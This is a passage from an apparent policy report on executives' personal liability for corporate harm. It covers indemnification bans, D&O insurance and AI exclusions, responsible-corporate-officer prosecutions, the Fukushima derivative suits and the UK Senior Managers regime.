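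They found that a ban on indemnification usually does more harm than good. Suppose, for example, that an employee with $2 million in savings faces a $1 million fine. The state convicts 5 percent of innocent employees and 50 percent of guilty ones. If companies can reimburse the fine, it costs an honest company $50,000 on average and a criminal one $500,000.

If the state bans reimbursement, companies have to offer higher wages instead. If an employee's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, a standard assumption about caution, an honest company has to pay about $67,000 more and a criminal one about $562,000 more. The ban makes crime less attractive by increasing the difference between the two from $450,000 to about $495,000. But a $1.1 million fine on the company would create the same difference and cost the honest company only $55,000 on average.

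Mullin and Snyder do find a reason to punish the employee as well when the company has too little money to pay its own fine. Suppose a crime would bring $10 million to a company with no other assets. A risk-neutral employee has $5 million in savings and wants at least $1 million for committing the crime. The company can promise the employee all $10 million if the crime goes undetected. If the state punishes only the company, the employee accepts as long as the chance of escaping detection is above 10 percent. If a conviction also costs the employee the $5 million, the chance must be above 40 percent.

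A ban on indemnification is unnecessary in this case, because after a conviction the company has no money to reimburse anyone. The same would be true after the $100 billion disaster. But Mullin and Snyder left D&O insurance for later work, and an insurer can still pay after the company is ruined. A rule meant to make executives pay after a catastrophe would therefore have to restrict insurance as well as indemnification.

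A ban on indemnification matters more for penalties that apply before any harm occurs, because the company is still solvent and can reimburse the manager. In the earlier illustration, a $150,000 fine for skipping the safety measure would deter the salaried manager if inspectors had a 10 percent chance of discovering the omission. Without a ban, the company could promise to reimburse the fine, at an average cost of $15,000, and gain $150 million from skipping the measure.

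In the model, the state would simply fine the company more. This works if courts are willing to impose the $1.5 billion fine needed in the example. If they are not, a ban could do more good than the model suggests, although the company might still get around it by paying a larger bonus.

Mullin and Snyder also found that a ban clearly helps in one case, when prosecutors offer an employee a smaller fine in return for evidence against the company. The offer gives the employee no incentive if the company will pay the fine anyway. American regulators have used a narrower ban. In 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission was requiring some defendants who settled with it to promise not to seek reimbursement or insurance money for their penalties.

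### Compulsory deductibles and insurers' supervision

Since 2009, Germany has required a company's D&O policy for its executives to include a deductible, a part of the damages that the policy leaves to the executive. Wagner describes the minimum as 10 percent of the damages or one and a half times the executive's fixed annual salary, whichever is smaller. If an executive with a fixed salary of €2 million owes the company €100 million, the deductible can be as low as €3 million.

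That is roughly the amount that would deter the salaried manager in the earlier illustration, but only if enforcement were certain. The deductible also applies only to damages owed to the company, not to claims from victims.

The German rule has had much less effect in practice because managers may buy a separate policy to cover the deductible. Wagner says most have done so, sometimes from the insurer that already covers the company. Wagner proposes banning such insurance, and a ban seems necessary if the deductible is to have any point.

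Even without a deductible, an insurer that expects to pay for misconduct has reason to inspect the company, demand changes or charge more, which could in theory make managers more careful. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people throughout the D&O industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010). They found that insurers considered a company's governance when setting prices but rarely monitored it afterwards or required improvements. They also found little sign that premiums differed enough to change how companies behaved.

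Catastrophes weaken insurers' incentives further, because the policy limit caps their liability too. Large companies buy cover in layers from many insurers. An insurer responsible for a $25 million layer loses the same amount whether a disaster causes $1 billion or $100 billion of harm, so it has reason to care about the chance of a disaster but not about how much worse it might get.

The Kirch case in Germany shows how much less an individual can pay than the company. The media owner Leo Kirch and his heirs sued Deutsche Bank and its former chief executive, Rolf Breuer, for more than €3 billion. The bank settled in 2014 for over €900 million. Its D&O policy had a limit of €500 million, but the insurers had denied coverage because Breuer was accused of causing the harm intentionally. According to press reports cited by Wagner, the bank and Breuer were then negotiating a personal payment of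 about €3 million, roughly 0.3 percent of the bank's settlement.

A manager can therefore escape most of the cost even when the insurers refuse to pay, because the company may not pursue its claim, and a ban on insurance would not fix that. Black and colleagues observe in a companion article on policy that whenever personal liability has seemed about to grow, markets and politicians have restored the old protection, as with the Delaware exculpation clause after *Van Gorkom*. They think the low risk may be justifiable, partly because directors also care about their reputations. But their argument mainly concerns outside directors and the interests of shareholders, so it does not settle what a company's leaders should risk when the company harms strangers.

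### Exclusions for AI

Some insurers have begun to withdraw cover for AI. In 2025, W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion for D&O and some other liability policies. It removes cover for claims arising from anyone's use, development or deployment of AI, including claims over inadequate policies and procedures for controlling AI. An oversight claim against the directors of an AI developer would almost certainly be excluded.

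The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard forms that many American insurers use, also produced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, available from January 2026. Such an exclusion applies only if the insurer adds it to a policy, and a large customer may be able to negotiate its removal.

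If an AI developer had both kinds of exclusion, neither its D&O policy nor its general liability policy might pay when its technology injured people. While the developer was solvent, it could still indemnify executives against the victims' claims if the executives had acted in good faith, but it could not pay damages that executives owed in a derivative suit. If a catastrophe ruined the company, its executives might have to pay for their own lawyers, and even a director with a good defence might have to settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

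Insurance exclusions could make executives more careful, but they might also drive competent people off the board. The exclusions apply equally to careful and reckless directors, so a director does not gain cover by insisting on a safety measure. An insurer that covered only developers with adequate testing would give them a better reason to test.

A rich developer may also be able to replace the missing cover. Since 2022, Delaware has expressly allowed a company to insure its managers through a captive insurer, which is usually a subsidiary that the company funds itself. A captive can pay derivative settlements that the company may not pay directly, but it cannot cover deliberate crime or fraud. Money that the company sets aside securely may remain available even after the company fails. A startup with little spare cash would find this much harder, so the exclusions may expose executives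 of small developers more than executives of the companies best able to cause a catastrophe.

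## Personal liability for pollution and industrial disasters

An executive's company or insurer cannot serve a prison sentence for them. The responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and pollution law extends the threat of prison even to managers who did not know about a violation. Some writers want a similar rule for AI.

### Convicting a manager for failing to prevent a violation

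The doctrine began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Some of the drugs it shipped were adulterated or mislabelled. A jury convicted Dotterweich but not the company, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four. The Court thought Congress had meant to place the risk on the people with a responsible share in selling the drugs, because customers had no way to check them.

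The Court applied the same rule to the head of a much larger company in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and wrote to Park about Baltimore. When they returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but they still found signs of rodents. Park said he had left the matter to dependable subordinates. The Court upheld his conviction, partly because he already had reason to know from the trouble in Philadelphia that this arrangement was not working.

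Prosecutors must prove that a violation occurred, that the manager's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent it or promptly correct it, and that the manager failed to do so. They do not have to prove knowledge or intent. A manager who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence, but must offer some evidence of it. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the manager had the power to prevent the violation.

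Courts interpret this defence narrowly. In *United States v. Y. Hata & Co.* (1976), birds were getting at the food in a Hawaiian warehouse, and the company was waiting for materials to build a cage around the food. A federal appeals court rejected the defence because the company could have thought of the cage sooner.

This standard is far stricter than Delaware's duty of oversight. Boeing's directors escaped liability for violations they knew about because managers were trying to fix them, whereas Park was convicted even though his staff had already improved the warehouse. But he was fined only $250.

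Under the Clean Water Act, "any responsible corporate officer" can be criminally liable. In *United States v. Iverson* (1998), an appeals court held that an officer qualifies if he has authority to control the activity that causes the pollution, even if he never uses it. Thomas Iverson, the president of a chemical company whose wastewater went into the sewers, was sentenced to a year in custody and fined $75,000.

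Pollution statutes often require more proof than food law does. Some offences apply only to people who act knowingly, and in *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil Co.* (1991) an appeals court held that a company president's position could not replace proof that he knew. The Clean Water Act's lesser offences require only ordinary negligence. Edward Hanousek, who supervised track work for an Alaskan railway, was at home when a contractor's digger broke an oil pipeline beside a river, but a jury found that he had negligently left the pipe unprotected. He was sentenced to six months in prison, six months in a halfway house and a $5,000 fine.

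### Prison for the DeCosters

Austin "Jack" DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa egg producer, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak with about 1,900 confirmed cases. Officials estimated that the true number was as high as 56,000, because most people with food poisoning are never tested. Before the outbreak, the company's hens and barns had repeatedly tested positive for salmonella, but it had not tested its eggs or kept them off the market.

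Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers. They said they had not known that the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine, and the company paid about $6.8 million.

The DeCosters argued that the Constitution does not allow prison for an offence that requires no guilty state of mind. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld their sentences two to one. The majority thought the men were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for their employees' actions. One judge in the majority stressed that the DeCosters had been negligent, while the dissenting judge thought the prosecution had not proved any guilty state of mind. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The decision is therefore good authority for jailing a negligent executive, but weaker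 authority for jailing one who took every reasonable precaution.

Other executives have received longer sentences under the same doctrine. Four managers at Synthes, a maker of medical devices, got five to nine months in prison after the company promoted a bone cement for spinal operations that regulators had not approved. Three patients had died during surgery. Three Purdue executives avoided prison in 2007 but agreed to pay $34.5 million between them. The government also barred them from federal health programmes for 12 years, though an appeals court later told officials to justify the length of the ban.

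### How often prosecutors charge individuals

Such cases are uncommon. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees hundreds of thousands of sites, but in fiscal year 2016 federal prosecutors charged 184 defendants in cases it investigated, and courts imposed a total of 93 years of imprisonment. In 2013 the figures were 281 defendants and 161 years. The defendants include companies and junior employees as well as senior managers.

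*The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), by the law professor Brandon Garrett, examined 306 cases between 2001 and 2014 in which companies settled criminal allegations of all kinds without a conviction. Prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of them.

Even the largest disasters rarely lead to long prison sentences. The explosion that began the Gulf of Mexico oil spill killed 11 workers. BP had to pay $20.8 billion over the spill, according to the Taipei Times, but nobody went to prison for it. Don Blankenship, the chief executive of Massey Energy, was convicted of conspiring to break mine-safety rules before the explosion that killed 29 miners. He served a year in prison, the maximum for that offence, and paid a $250,000 fine.

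If the chance of conviction after a disaster is 10 percent, only a sentence at least as bad as losing $15 million would deter the salaried manager in the earlier illustration. Three months in prison might not be enough, especially for a manager who thinks prosecutors will blame a subordinate.

### Paying to clean up

Managers can also be liable for pollution in civil cases without proof of fault. The American clean-up law of 1980, known as CERCLA or Superfund, makes several groups pay for removing hazardous waste, including the owners and operators of a site and anyone who arranged for waste to go there. They are liable even if they were careful and the dumping was legal at the time. One of them may have to pay the whole bill if there is no reasonable way to divide it.

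In 1971 the chemical company NEPACCO buried 85 drums of waste containing dioxin on a Missouri farm. Its vice president, John Lee, had approved the plan. By the time the government sued, the company had long since sold its assets. In *United States v. Northeastern Pharmaceutical & Chemical Co.* (1986), an appeals court held Lee personally liable because he had arranged the disposal. It did not treat him as the operator of the farm site, although lawyers often cite the case in disputes about operator liability.

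The Supreme Court defined an operator in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), which concerned a polluted chemical plant in Michigan and its former parent company. An operator must manage, direct or conduct operations specifically related to pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about compliance with environmental rules. General supervision of a subsidiary is not enough. The ruling gave parent companies more protection from such claims, and economists have since used it to test whether that protection increased pollution.

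Courts apply the same definition to individuals. In *Browning-Ferris Industries of Illinois v. Ter Maat* (1999), an appeals court considered whether the president of two companies that had run a landfill was personally liable. It said he would be if he had personally supervised the landfill's daily operation, for example by deciding where waste went or how to stop it from leaking, but not if he had only managed the companies' business.

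The test resembles the ordinary rule that an officer must take part in a tort to be personally liable for it. It covers a manager who chooses a cheap and dangerous way to dispose of waste, but it may not cover a chief executive who sets a budget too small for safer disposal. It also gives senior managers a reason to avoid decisions about waste.

### When the polluter is insolvent

Ontario went further with Northstar Aerospace, which made aircraft parts in Cambridge. An industrial solvent from the plant had contaminated groundwater under hundreds of homes, and Northstar was already cleaning it up when it became insolvent in 2012. Courts treated the province's claim for the clean-up like an ordinary unsecured debt, so the proceeds from selling the business went to other creditors first.

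The environment ministry then ordered former directors and officers to take over the work. Ontario law allowed this because they had managed or controlled the company, and the ministry did not have to show that any of them had caused the pollution. They appealed, but had to pay for the work in the meantime. In 2013, twelve of them settled for C$4.75 million, an average of about C$400,000 each before any insurance or other reimbursement.

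This money contributed meaningfully to the clean-up, which is unusual for personal liability, but only because the clean-up cost little compared with a catastrophe. The order also gave directors mixed incentives. A board that expects such an order has a reason to set aside clean-up money while the company still has some. But if liability depends on position rather than fault, a careful director is as exposed as a careless one, and the safest course may be to resign when the company gets into trouble.

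The executives of Freedom Industries in West Virginia faced criminal charges. In January 2014 about 10,000 gallons of a chemical used to clean coal leaked from one of the company's tanks into the Elk River, just upstream of a drinking-water intake. Some 300,000 people could not use their tap water for days. The company filed for bankruptcy eight days after the leak.

Six people pleaded guilty to pollution offences, and a court sentenced them as follows.

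| Person | Role | Sentence | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Southern | President at the time of the leak | 30 days in prison | $20,000 |
| Dennis Farrell | Former president and part-owner | 30 days in prison | $20,000 |
| William Tis | Former officer and part-owner | Probation | $20,000 |
| Charles Herzing | Former officer and part-owner | Probation | $20,000 |
| Robert Reynolds | Environmental manager | Probation | $10,000 |
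| Michael Burdette | Plant manager | Probation | $2,500 |

The fines came to $92,500. Researchers at Marshall University estimated that the leak had cost local businesses $61 million, over 600 times the fines. Residents and businesses later obtained a settlement of up to $151 million, mainly from the water company and the manufacturer of the chemical, which, unlike Freedom, could pay.

The fines were also small compared with the cost of prevention. Freedom had known that the wall meant to contain leaks was in poor condition, and about $1 million had been set aside to repair it. A $20,000 fine gives an owner with a large stake in the company little extra reason to spend that money sooner. The prison terms may have mattered more, but only two of the six went to prison, each for a month.

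### The largest award ever made against executives

A Japanese court went to the other extreme. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable for the damage without proof of fault. TEPCO could not afford this, so the state paid through a special fund. In November 2026 Japan's Board of Audit estimated that the state would recover the money in fiscal year 2050 at the earliest, or 15 years later if TEPCO's share price did not rise, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* (2026).

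TEPCO's shareholders brought a derivative suit against five former executives in 2012, eventually demanding that they pay the company 22 trillion yen. The dispute centred on a 2002 assessment in which a government earthquake research body warned that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along a trench off Japan's east coast, including off Fukushima, where none was on record. The body estimated the chance of such an earthquake in any particular stretch of the trench at about 6 percent over 30 years.

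In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant, where the first four reactors stood 10 metres above the sea. In June they presented this result to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, and told him that keeping the water out would take a wall about 10 metres high. Muto decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the assessment first, and did not order the work. When the tsunami came, the plant still had no defence against a wave above 10 metres.

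The Tokyo District Court ruled for the shareholders in July 2022. It held that the assessment was credible enough to require prompt action, and that four of the executives could have prevented the accident: former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, former president Masataka Shimizu, and former vice presidents Ichiro Takekuro and Muto. It found that the fifth, Akio Komori, had also neglected his duty, but only from about July 2010, when it was probably too late to finish the defences in time.

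The court ordered the four former executives to pay TEPCO a total of 13.321 trillion yen, about $97 billion at the time (Courts of Japan, 2022). Of this, 7.08 trillion yen was for compensation to victims, 4.62 trillion for decontamination and 1.62 trillion for decommissioning the plant. It was the first time a court had held former TEPCO managers liable for the accident, according to Johnston (2022), in *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company over Fukushima*.

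The four former executives could never have paid the award. Free Malaysia Today's *Ex-bosses of Fukushima plant operator appeal US$98 bil verdict* (2022) described it as largely symbolic for this reason. Even if each had a fortune of 1 billion yen, or about $7 million, together they could have paid only 0.03 percent of the award. The court also added interest at 5 percent a year from June 2017, or about 1.8 billion yen a day, which would have used up all four fortunes in less than three days.

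An award one thousandth of the size would still have taken everything the defendants had, so the larger amount added nothing to the threat. A defendant's death can further reduce the amount that can be recovered. Katsumata died in October 2024, and the only heir who did not renounce the inheritance accepted it on terms that limit liability to the assets in his estate.

### Why the High Court reversed the award

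On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court cancelled the whole award. In its judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, the court first ruled in the shareholders' favour that they did not have to show the executives could have foreseen a wave as large as the one that came, because any wave above 10 metres could have caused a meltdown.

The High Court then considered how strong the warning had to be. It reasoned that if such a wave might arrive at any moment, running the plant while workers built defences would have been unacceptable, and the executives would have had a duty to shut it down. The evidence therefore had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown to everyone affected, including people who cared more about the electricity supply than about the risk of an accident.

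This was a demanding standard. TEPCO would also have had to close its second Fukushima plant, which would have flooded too according to the same calculation. The two plants generated about 23 percent of the electricity used in TEPCO's region. Fuel for conventional power stations cost 6.9 to 11.2 yen per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 yen for nuclear fuel, and expanding nuclear power was national policy.

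The High Court found the 2002 assessment insufficient. The body that wrote it had rated its confidence in the location and probability of the earthquake as "somewhat low". The national disaster council and two local prefectures had not used the assessment in their planning, and TEPCO's regulator had accepted the company's proposal to treat it as a subject for research. When TEPCO told other power companies and outside scholars about its plan for further study, none objected. Even the engineers who had calculated the 15.7-metre wave felt no urgency.

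Some of this evidence can support the opposite conclusion. Staff at another nuclear operator, Japan Atomic Power, asked in internal meetings whether such a delay was acceptable, although the company accepted it. The company also started work on extra defences at its own plant in late 2008 and finished them within a year. A parliamentary commission called the accident "manmade" in 2012 and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the government and the regulators, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. If the commission was right, the regulator's silence was poor evidence that the danger was remote.

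The shareholders also claimed that the executives had failed to set up a proper system for managing risk, which is similar to an oversight claim in Delaware. The High Court rejected this claim because the shareholders had not specified what system was missing, and because the executives could not be liable for an accident they could not foresee, whatever system they had.

The criminal case had already failed on similar grounds. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel voted twice to prosecute Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto. Court-appointed lawyers then charged them with professional negligence causing death and injury, including the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, published by the anti-nuclear group CNIC. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the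 Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023.

The Supreme Court made the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto final on 5 March 2025, after Katsumata's death had ended the case against him. The law professor Maeda considered the acquittals the expected result under Japanese case law on negligence in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (前田, 2025). No executive went to prison for the accident, and as things stand, none owes TEPCO anything for it.

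### Dangers on which experts disagree

In a 2008 survey, eight seismologists weighed three views about tsunami earthquakes. On average, they gave 32.5 percent to the view that these earthquakes would happen only where they had happened before, 28.75 percent to the view that they could happen anywhere along the trench but would be weaker in the south, where Fukushima lies, and 38.75 percent to the view that they could be equally strong everywhere. On average, then, the experts thought it about twice as likely as not that such an earthquake could strike off Fukushima, but the High Court still considered this insufficient.

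Its reasoning has the strange consequence that the worse a possible accident is, the stronger the evidence must be before managers have to do anything, because the law would require a more drastic response. A danger that would justify a cheap precaution but not a shutdown may then create no duty.

A calculation made for this report shows why the difference matters. The two Fukushima plants generated roughly 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and replacing that power would have cost at least 400 billion yen a year in extra fuel. An analysis that TEPCO received in 2004 put the chance of a 10-metre wave at slightly under 1 in 100,000 a year. Another, finished just after the accident, put it at slightly under 1 in 10,000. If the harm is valued at the 13.3 trillion yen award, the expected loss was about 130 million yen a year on the first estimate and 1.3 billion yen on the second. Even if the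 6 percent figure was right and every such earthquake would have caused a meltdown, the expected loss would have been only about 27 billion yen a year.

On these figures, a shutdown would have cost far more than it was worth, so the High Court had good reason to demand strong evidence for one. But an expected loss of 1 billion to 27 billion yen a year could have justified watertight doors or a backup generator on higher ground, depending on their cost. The shareholders argued that TEPCO could have made the buildings watertight in about two years, and the tsunami came 33 months after the June 2008 meeting.

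The High Court gave two answers. It did not believe anyone before 2011 would have relied on watertight buildings alone, because engineers then protected nuclear plants mainly by keeping water off the site. It also thought the plant would have had to stay closed while the work was done. Under the first answer, a whole industry is excused if it follows its own common practice. Under the second, a partial precaution would be unacceptable because it leaves some risk for two years, even though doing nothing leaves a greater risk for longer.

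According to MarketBeat, the shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, said the ruling would mean that nobody could be liable for neglecting safety, because earthquakes and tsunamis remain unpredictable. The High Court tried to prevent this by writing that, after Fukushima, courts should accept less specific warnings as enough and hold the directors of nuclear companies to a heavier duty. This may help with the next tsunami, but it offers little protection against another industry's first disaster.

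Executives can still learn from the case how to defend their response to a disputed danger. The High Court held that it was not unreasonable for Muto to commission a study after he told the rest of the industry and heard no objection. Further study is often the right response to uncertainty, but if it is enough to avoid liability, managers have little personal reason to install temporary protection while they wait for the results.

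Under a rule like the one in *Park*, prosecutors would not have to argue about foreseeability. They would have to prove only that the plant broke a specific requirement and that the manager could have prevented it. A requirement that backup power survive a 15-metre wave would have been specific enough for such a case. Japan had no such requirement, and its regulator was unlikely to write one, since it was content to leave the 2002 assessment for further research.

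The shareholders said they would appeal to Japan's Supreme Court, according to TerraDaily. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

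## Personal liability in financial law

A bank's failure can cost other people far more than its shareholders can lose. In 2008 and 2009 the British government put £45.5 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland to keep it open, and many people who had never owned a bank share lost their jobs in the financial crisis. Governments have tried for centuries to prevent such failures by putting bankers' own money at risk. Regulators also license banks, inspect them regularly and vet many of their managers, so they can punish a manager without waiting for a disaster.

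### Why a bank's share price is a poor guide

Armour and Gordon (2013) argue in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* that even a bank's own shareholders can suffer when its managers try to maximise its share price. If the bank is important enough to the financial system, its failure also lowers the value of their shares in other companies.

Suppose an investor has $1,000 in a bank and $99,000 in other companies. A riskier strategy would raise the bank's value by 5 percent, even after allowing for the greater chance of failure, so the investor would gain $50. But the strategy would also add 1 percentage point to the chance of a crisis that would cut the value of the other investments by 20 percent, an average loss of $198. On average, the investor would lose $148 overall, while managers whose pay depends on the bank's share price would gain.

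Armour and Gordon think the business judgment rule makes sense for ordinary companies but leads to excessive risk-taking at such banks. In a 2014 article in the *Journal of Legal Analysis*, they propose making directors and officers liable, partly to supplement and partly to replace the detailed rules that followed the crisis. Delaware's Court of Chancery has since rejected a similar argument about diversified investors in the case against Meta's leaders, so the proposal would probably need legislation.

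The argument counts only investors' losses. Schwarcz (*Misalignment*, 2015) points out that much of the harm from such a failure falls on outsiders, so managers whose interests match their investors' would still take too much risk. Whether or not outsiders' losses are counted, a court would have to tell a reckless strategy from a reasonable one, which Spamann thought might be too difficult in cases about bank managers.

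### Naming the person responsible in advance

In 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame for the crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The government responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforce it together.

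A bank needs a regulator's approval before appointing someone to a senior management role, such as chief executive, head of finance or chair of the board. The bank gives each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities and must assign certain duties, such as oversight of outsourcing, to a named person. The certification part of the regime covers less senior staff who could do significant harm, and the bank itself must check every year that they are fit for their jobs.

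Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and follows the rules. They must also take reasonable steps when they delegate work. A regulator can fine or ban a manager who fails to do this, even if the bank is healthy and nobody has lost money.

The bank has to name the responsible person beforehand, so managers find it harder to claim afterwards that a problem was someone else's job. Coffee described such claims as a difficulty in large companies.

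Under the first version of the law, if a breach occurred in a manager's area, the manager would also have had to prove that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The government dropped this requirement before the regime began, and a regulator now has to prove that the manager did not take such steps. In *UK invites more bank failures by backtracking on executive liability*, the economist Kay (2015) criticised the government for retreating from the commission's recommendations. The duty is still much stricter than Delaware's duty of oversight, which requires bad faith, but milder than the American rule under which John Park was convicted over rodents in his company's warehouse.

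### The TSB case and the record of enforcement

Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of the British bank TSB, was responsible for moving its 5.2 million customers to a new computer system. SABIS, a subsidiary of TSB's Spanish parent company, relied on other suppliers to build the system. When TSB switched to it in April 2018, its online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and the problems affected all 550 branches.

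Less than three weeks earlier, SABIS had sent TSB a letter saying it was confident the system would be ready. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), parts of the letter were statements of good intentions, not facts about completed work, and some suppliers had attached caveats to their own assurances. Abarca relied on the letter without checking whether SABIS had questioned those assurances, and the letter was not included in the board's papers. He had also not made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after earlier, smaller launches went badly.

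The PRA fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. It did not accuse him of dishonesty. In Delaware, someone suing on TSB's behalf would have had to prove at least gross negligence, and a written assurance from the supplier would have been a good defence.

TSB had to pay £48.65 million, almost 600 times Abarca's fine. But that fine was worth about $100,000, not far below the $150,000 that would make the salaried manager in the earlier illustration buy the safety measure if the chance of enforcement were 10 percent.

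The actual chance is probably lower. The FCA closed 30 investigations of senior managers between January 2022 and 2024, according to *Reference Case Number*, its answer to a freedom-of-information request. That count excludes two investigations in which it dropped the suspected breaches of the regime. Two of the 30 ended in a fine or public censure, none in a ban, and 28 in no formal action. Some of the managers in those 28 cases had presumably done nothing wrong. But if 7 percent of investigations lead to a penalty, the fine in the illustration would have to be $225,000, and higher still if many breaches are never investigated.

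The regime produced only one penalty for a senior manager in its first seven years, according to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban and a second fine, reduced to £1.1 million, because Staley had recklessly approved a letter that misled the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (judgment described in Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*). Neither case was about a risk to the bank's survival.

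The FCA has been more active recently. From the start of 2026 to 25 August, it fined 12 individuals a total of £4.6 million and banned at least six of them (FCA, 2026). Several of these cases fell under other rules. Most concerned dishonesty, insider dealing or misleading investors, and none concerned a bank that took too much risk.

Three of the 12 were the former chief executive and two former finance directors of Carillion, a construction company that collapsed in 2018. The FCA found that Carillion had misled investors and would have fined it about £38 million, but the company had no money left. The three executives had to pay £609,400 between them. This was less than 2 percent of the fine Carillion would have faced, but it shows that a regulator can still penalise managers when the company cannot pay.

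British regulators also prevent others from paying such fines. A firm may not pay a fine that the FCA imposes on a current or former employee, or arrange or claim on insurance that would cover it. Insurance can still pay for the manager's lawyers. A bank could offer higher salaries to make up for the risk, but it cannot promise to reimburse a particular fine. That kind of promise would defeat the $150,000 penalty in the illustration.

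### Loosening the regime

In July 2025 the government proposed cutting the regime's administrative burden by half. After consultation, it confirmed most of its plans in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Under these plans, Parliament would remove the certification rules from the statute and let the regulators decide what replaces them. For some senior posts, a firm would only have to notify the regulator of an appointment, not wait for approval.

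The regulators made smaller changes to their own rules in April and July 2026. In October they proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA estimates would save firms £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). The bill that would make the statutory changes was still before the House of Commons in late November.

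These reforms mostly affect paperwork and junior staff. Senior managers would keep their duty to take reasonable steps, whether a regulator approved their appointment or was only notified of it. Lawyers have warned that notification could let unsuitable people into senior posts, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*, but the approval process was already lenient. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and firms withdrew 98. By the end of that year, the PRA had never formally rejected one.

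AI may further strain the regime. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) summarises the Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance, which found that managers may struggle to show they took reasonable steps when an AI system acts largely on its own and people only monitor it. No respondents to the review wanted to change who is accountable, but the law firm expects regulators to publish more guidance on what counts as reasonable.

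### The crime of causing a bank to fail

Section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* made it a crime for a senior manager to take a decision that causes a bank to fail. The manager must have known that the decision might cause the failure, and their conduct must have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. A manager who agreed to the decision, or did not take available steps to prevent it, can also commit the offence. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. The offence covers banks, building societies and some large investment firms.

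The decision does not have to break any other law, so a board that knowingly makes a lawful but reckless gamble with the bank's survival could be guilty. In Delaware, the same board would almost certainly owe the bank nothing. But section 36 protects the bank and does not directly protect the public, so managers who do enormous harm to outsiders commit no offence under it if the bank survives.

No prosecution under section 36 has come to light since it took effect in March 2016. Few British banks have failed in that time, and the best known, the UK arm of Silicon Valley Bank, failed because of a run on its American parent. Prosecutors would also find it hard to prove that one decision caused a bank to fail, because banks usually fail after a series of decisions and a change in the markets.

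A low chance of conviction weakens the threat of prison. Suppose a strategy would earn a manager an extra £1 million and add 2 percentage points to the chance that the bank fails. If prosecutors convict the manager after one failure in 20, prison would have to be as bad as losing £1 billion to deter a risk-neutral manager.

City AM's *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016) called the offence a "paper tiger" on the day it took effect. The law professors Black and Kershaw, in *Criminalising Bank managers*, report that the parliamentary commission knew prosecution would be difficult but hoped the threat would make managers "pause for thought". Black and Kershaw warned that the deterrent effect would weaken, and might disappear, if nobody ever brought a case or if prosecutors lost one.

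### Suits over failed American banks

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures its deposits, usually takes charge of it and can sue its directors and officers on the bank's behalf. Under a 1989 law, the FDIC can recover damages from them for gross negligence even if state law would protect them. In *Atherton v. FDIC* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the FDIC can also sue for ordinary negligence where state law allows it.

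Unlike shareholders in Delaware, the FDIC therefore does not have to prove bad faith or persuade a court that the board was biased. Some of the money it recovers goes to outsiders, namely depositors and the insurance fund that repaid them. But it can sue this way only after the bank has failed, and damages cover the bank's losses, not the harm to the wider economy.

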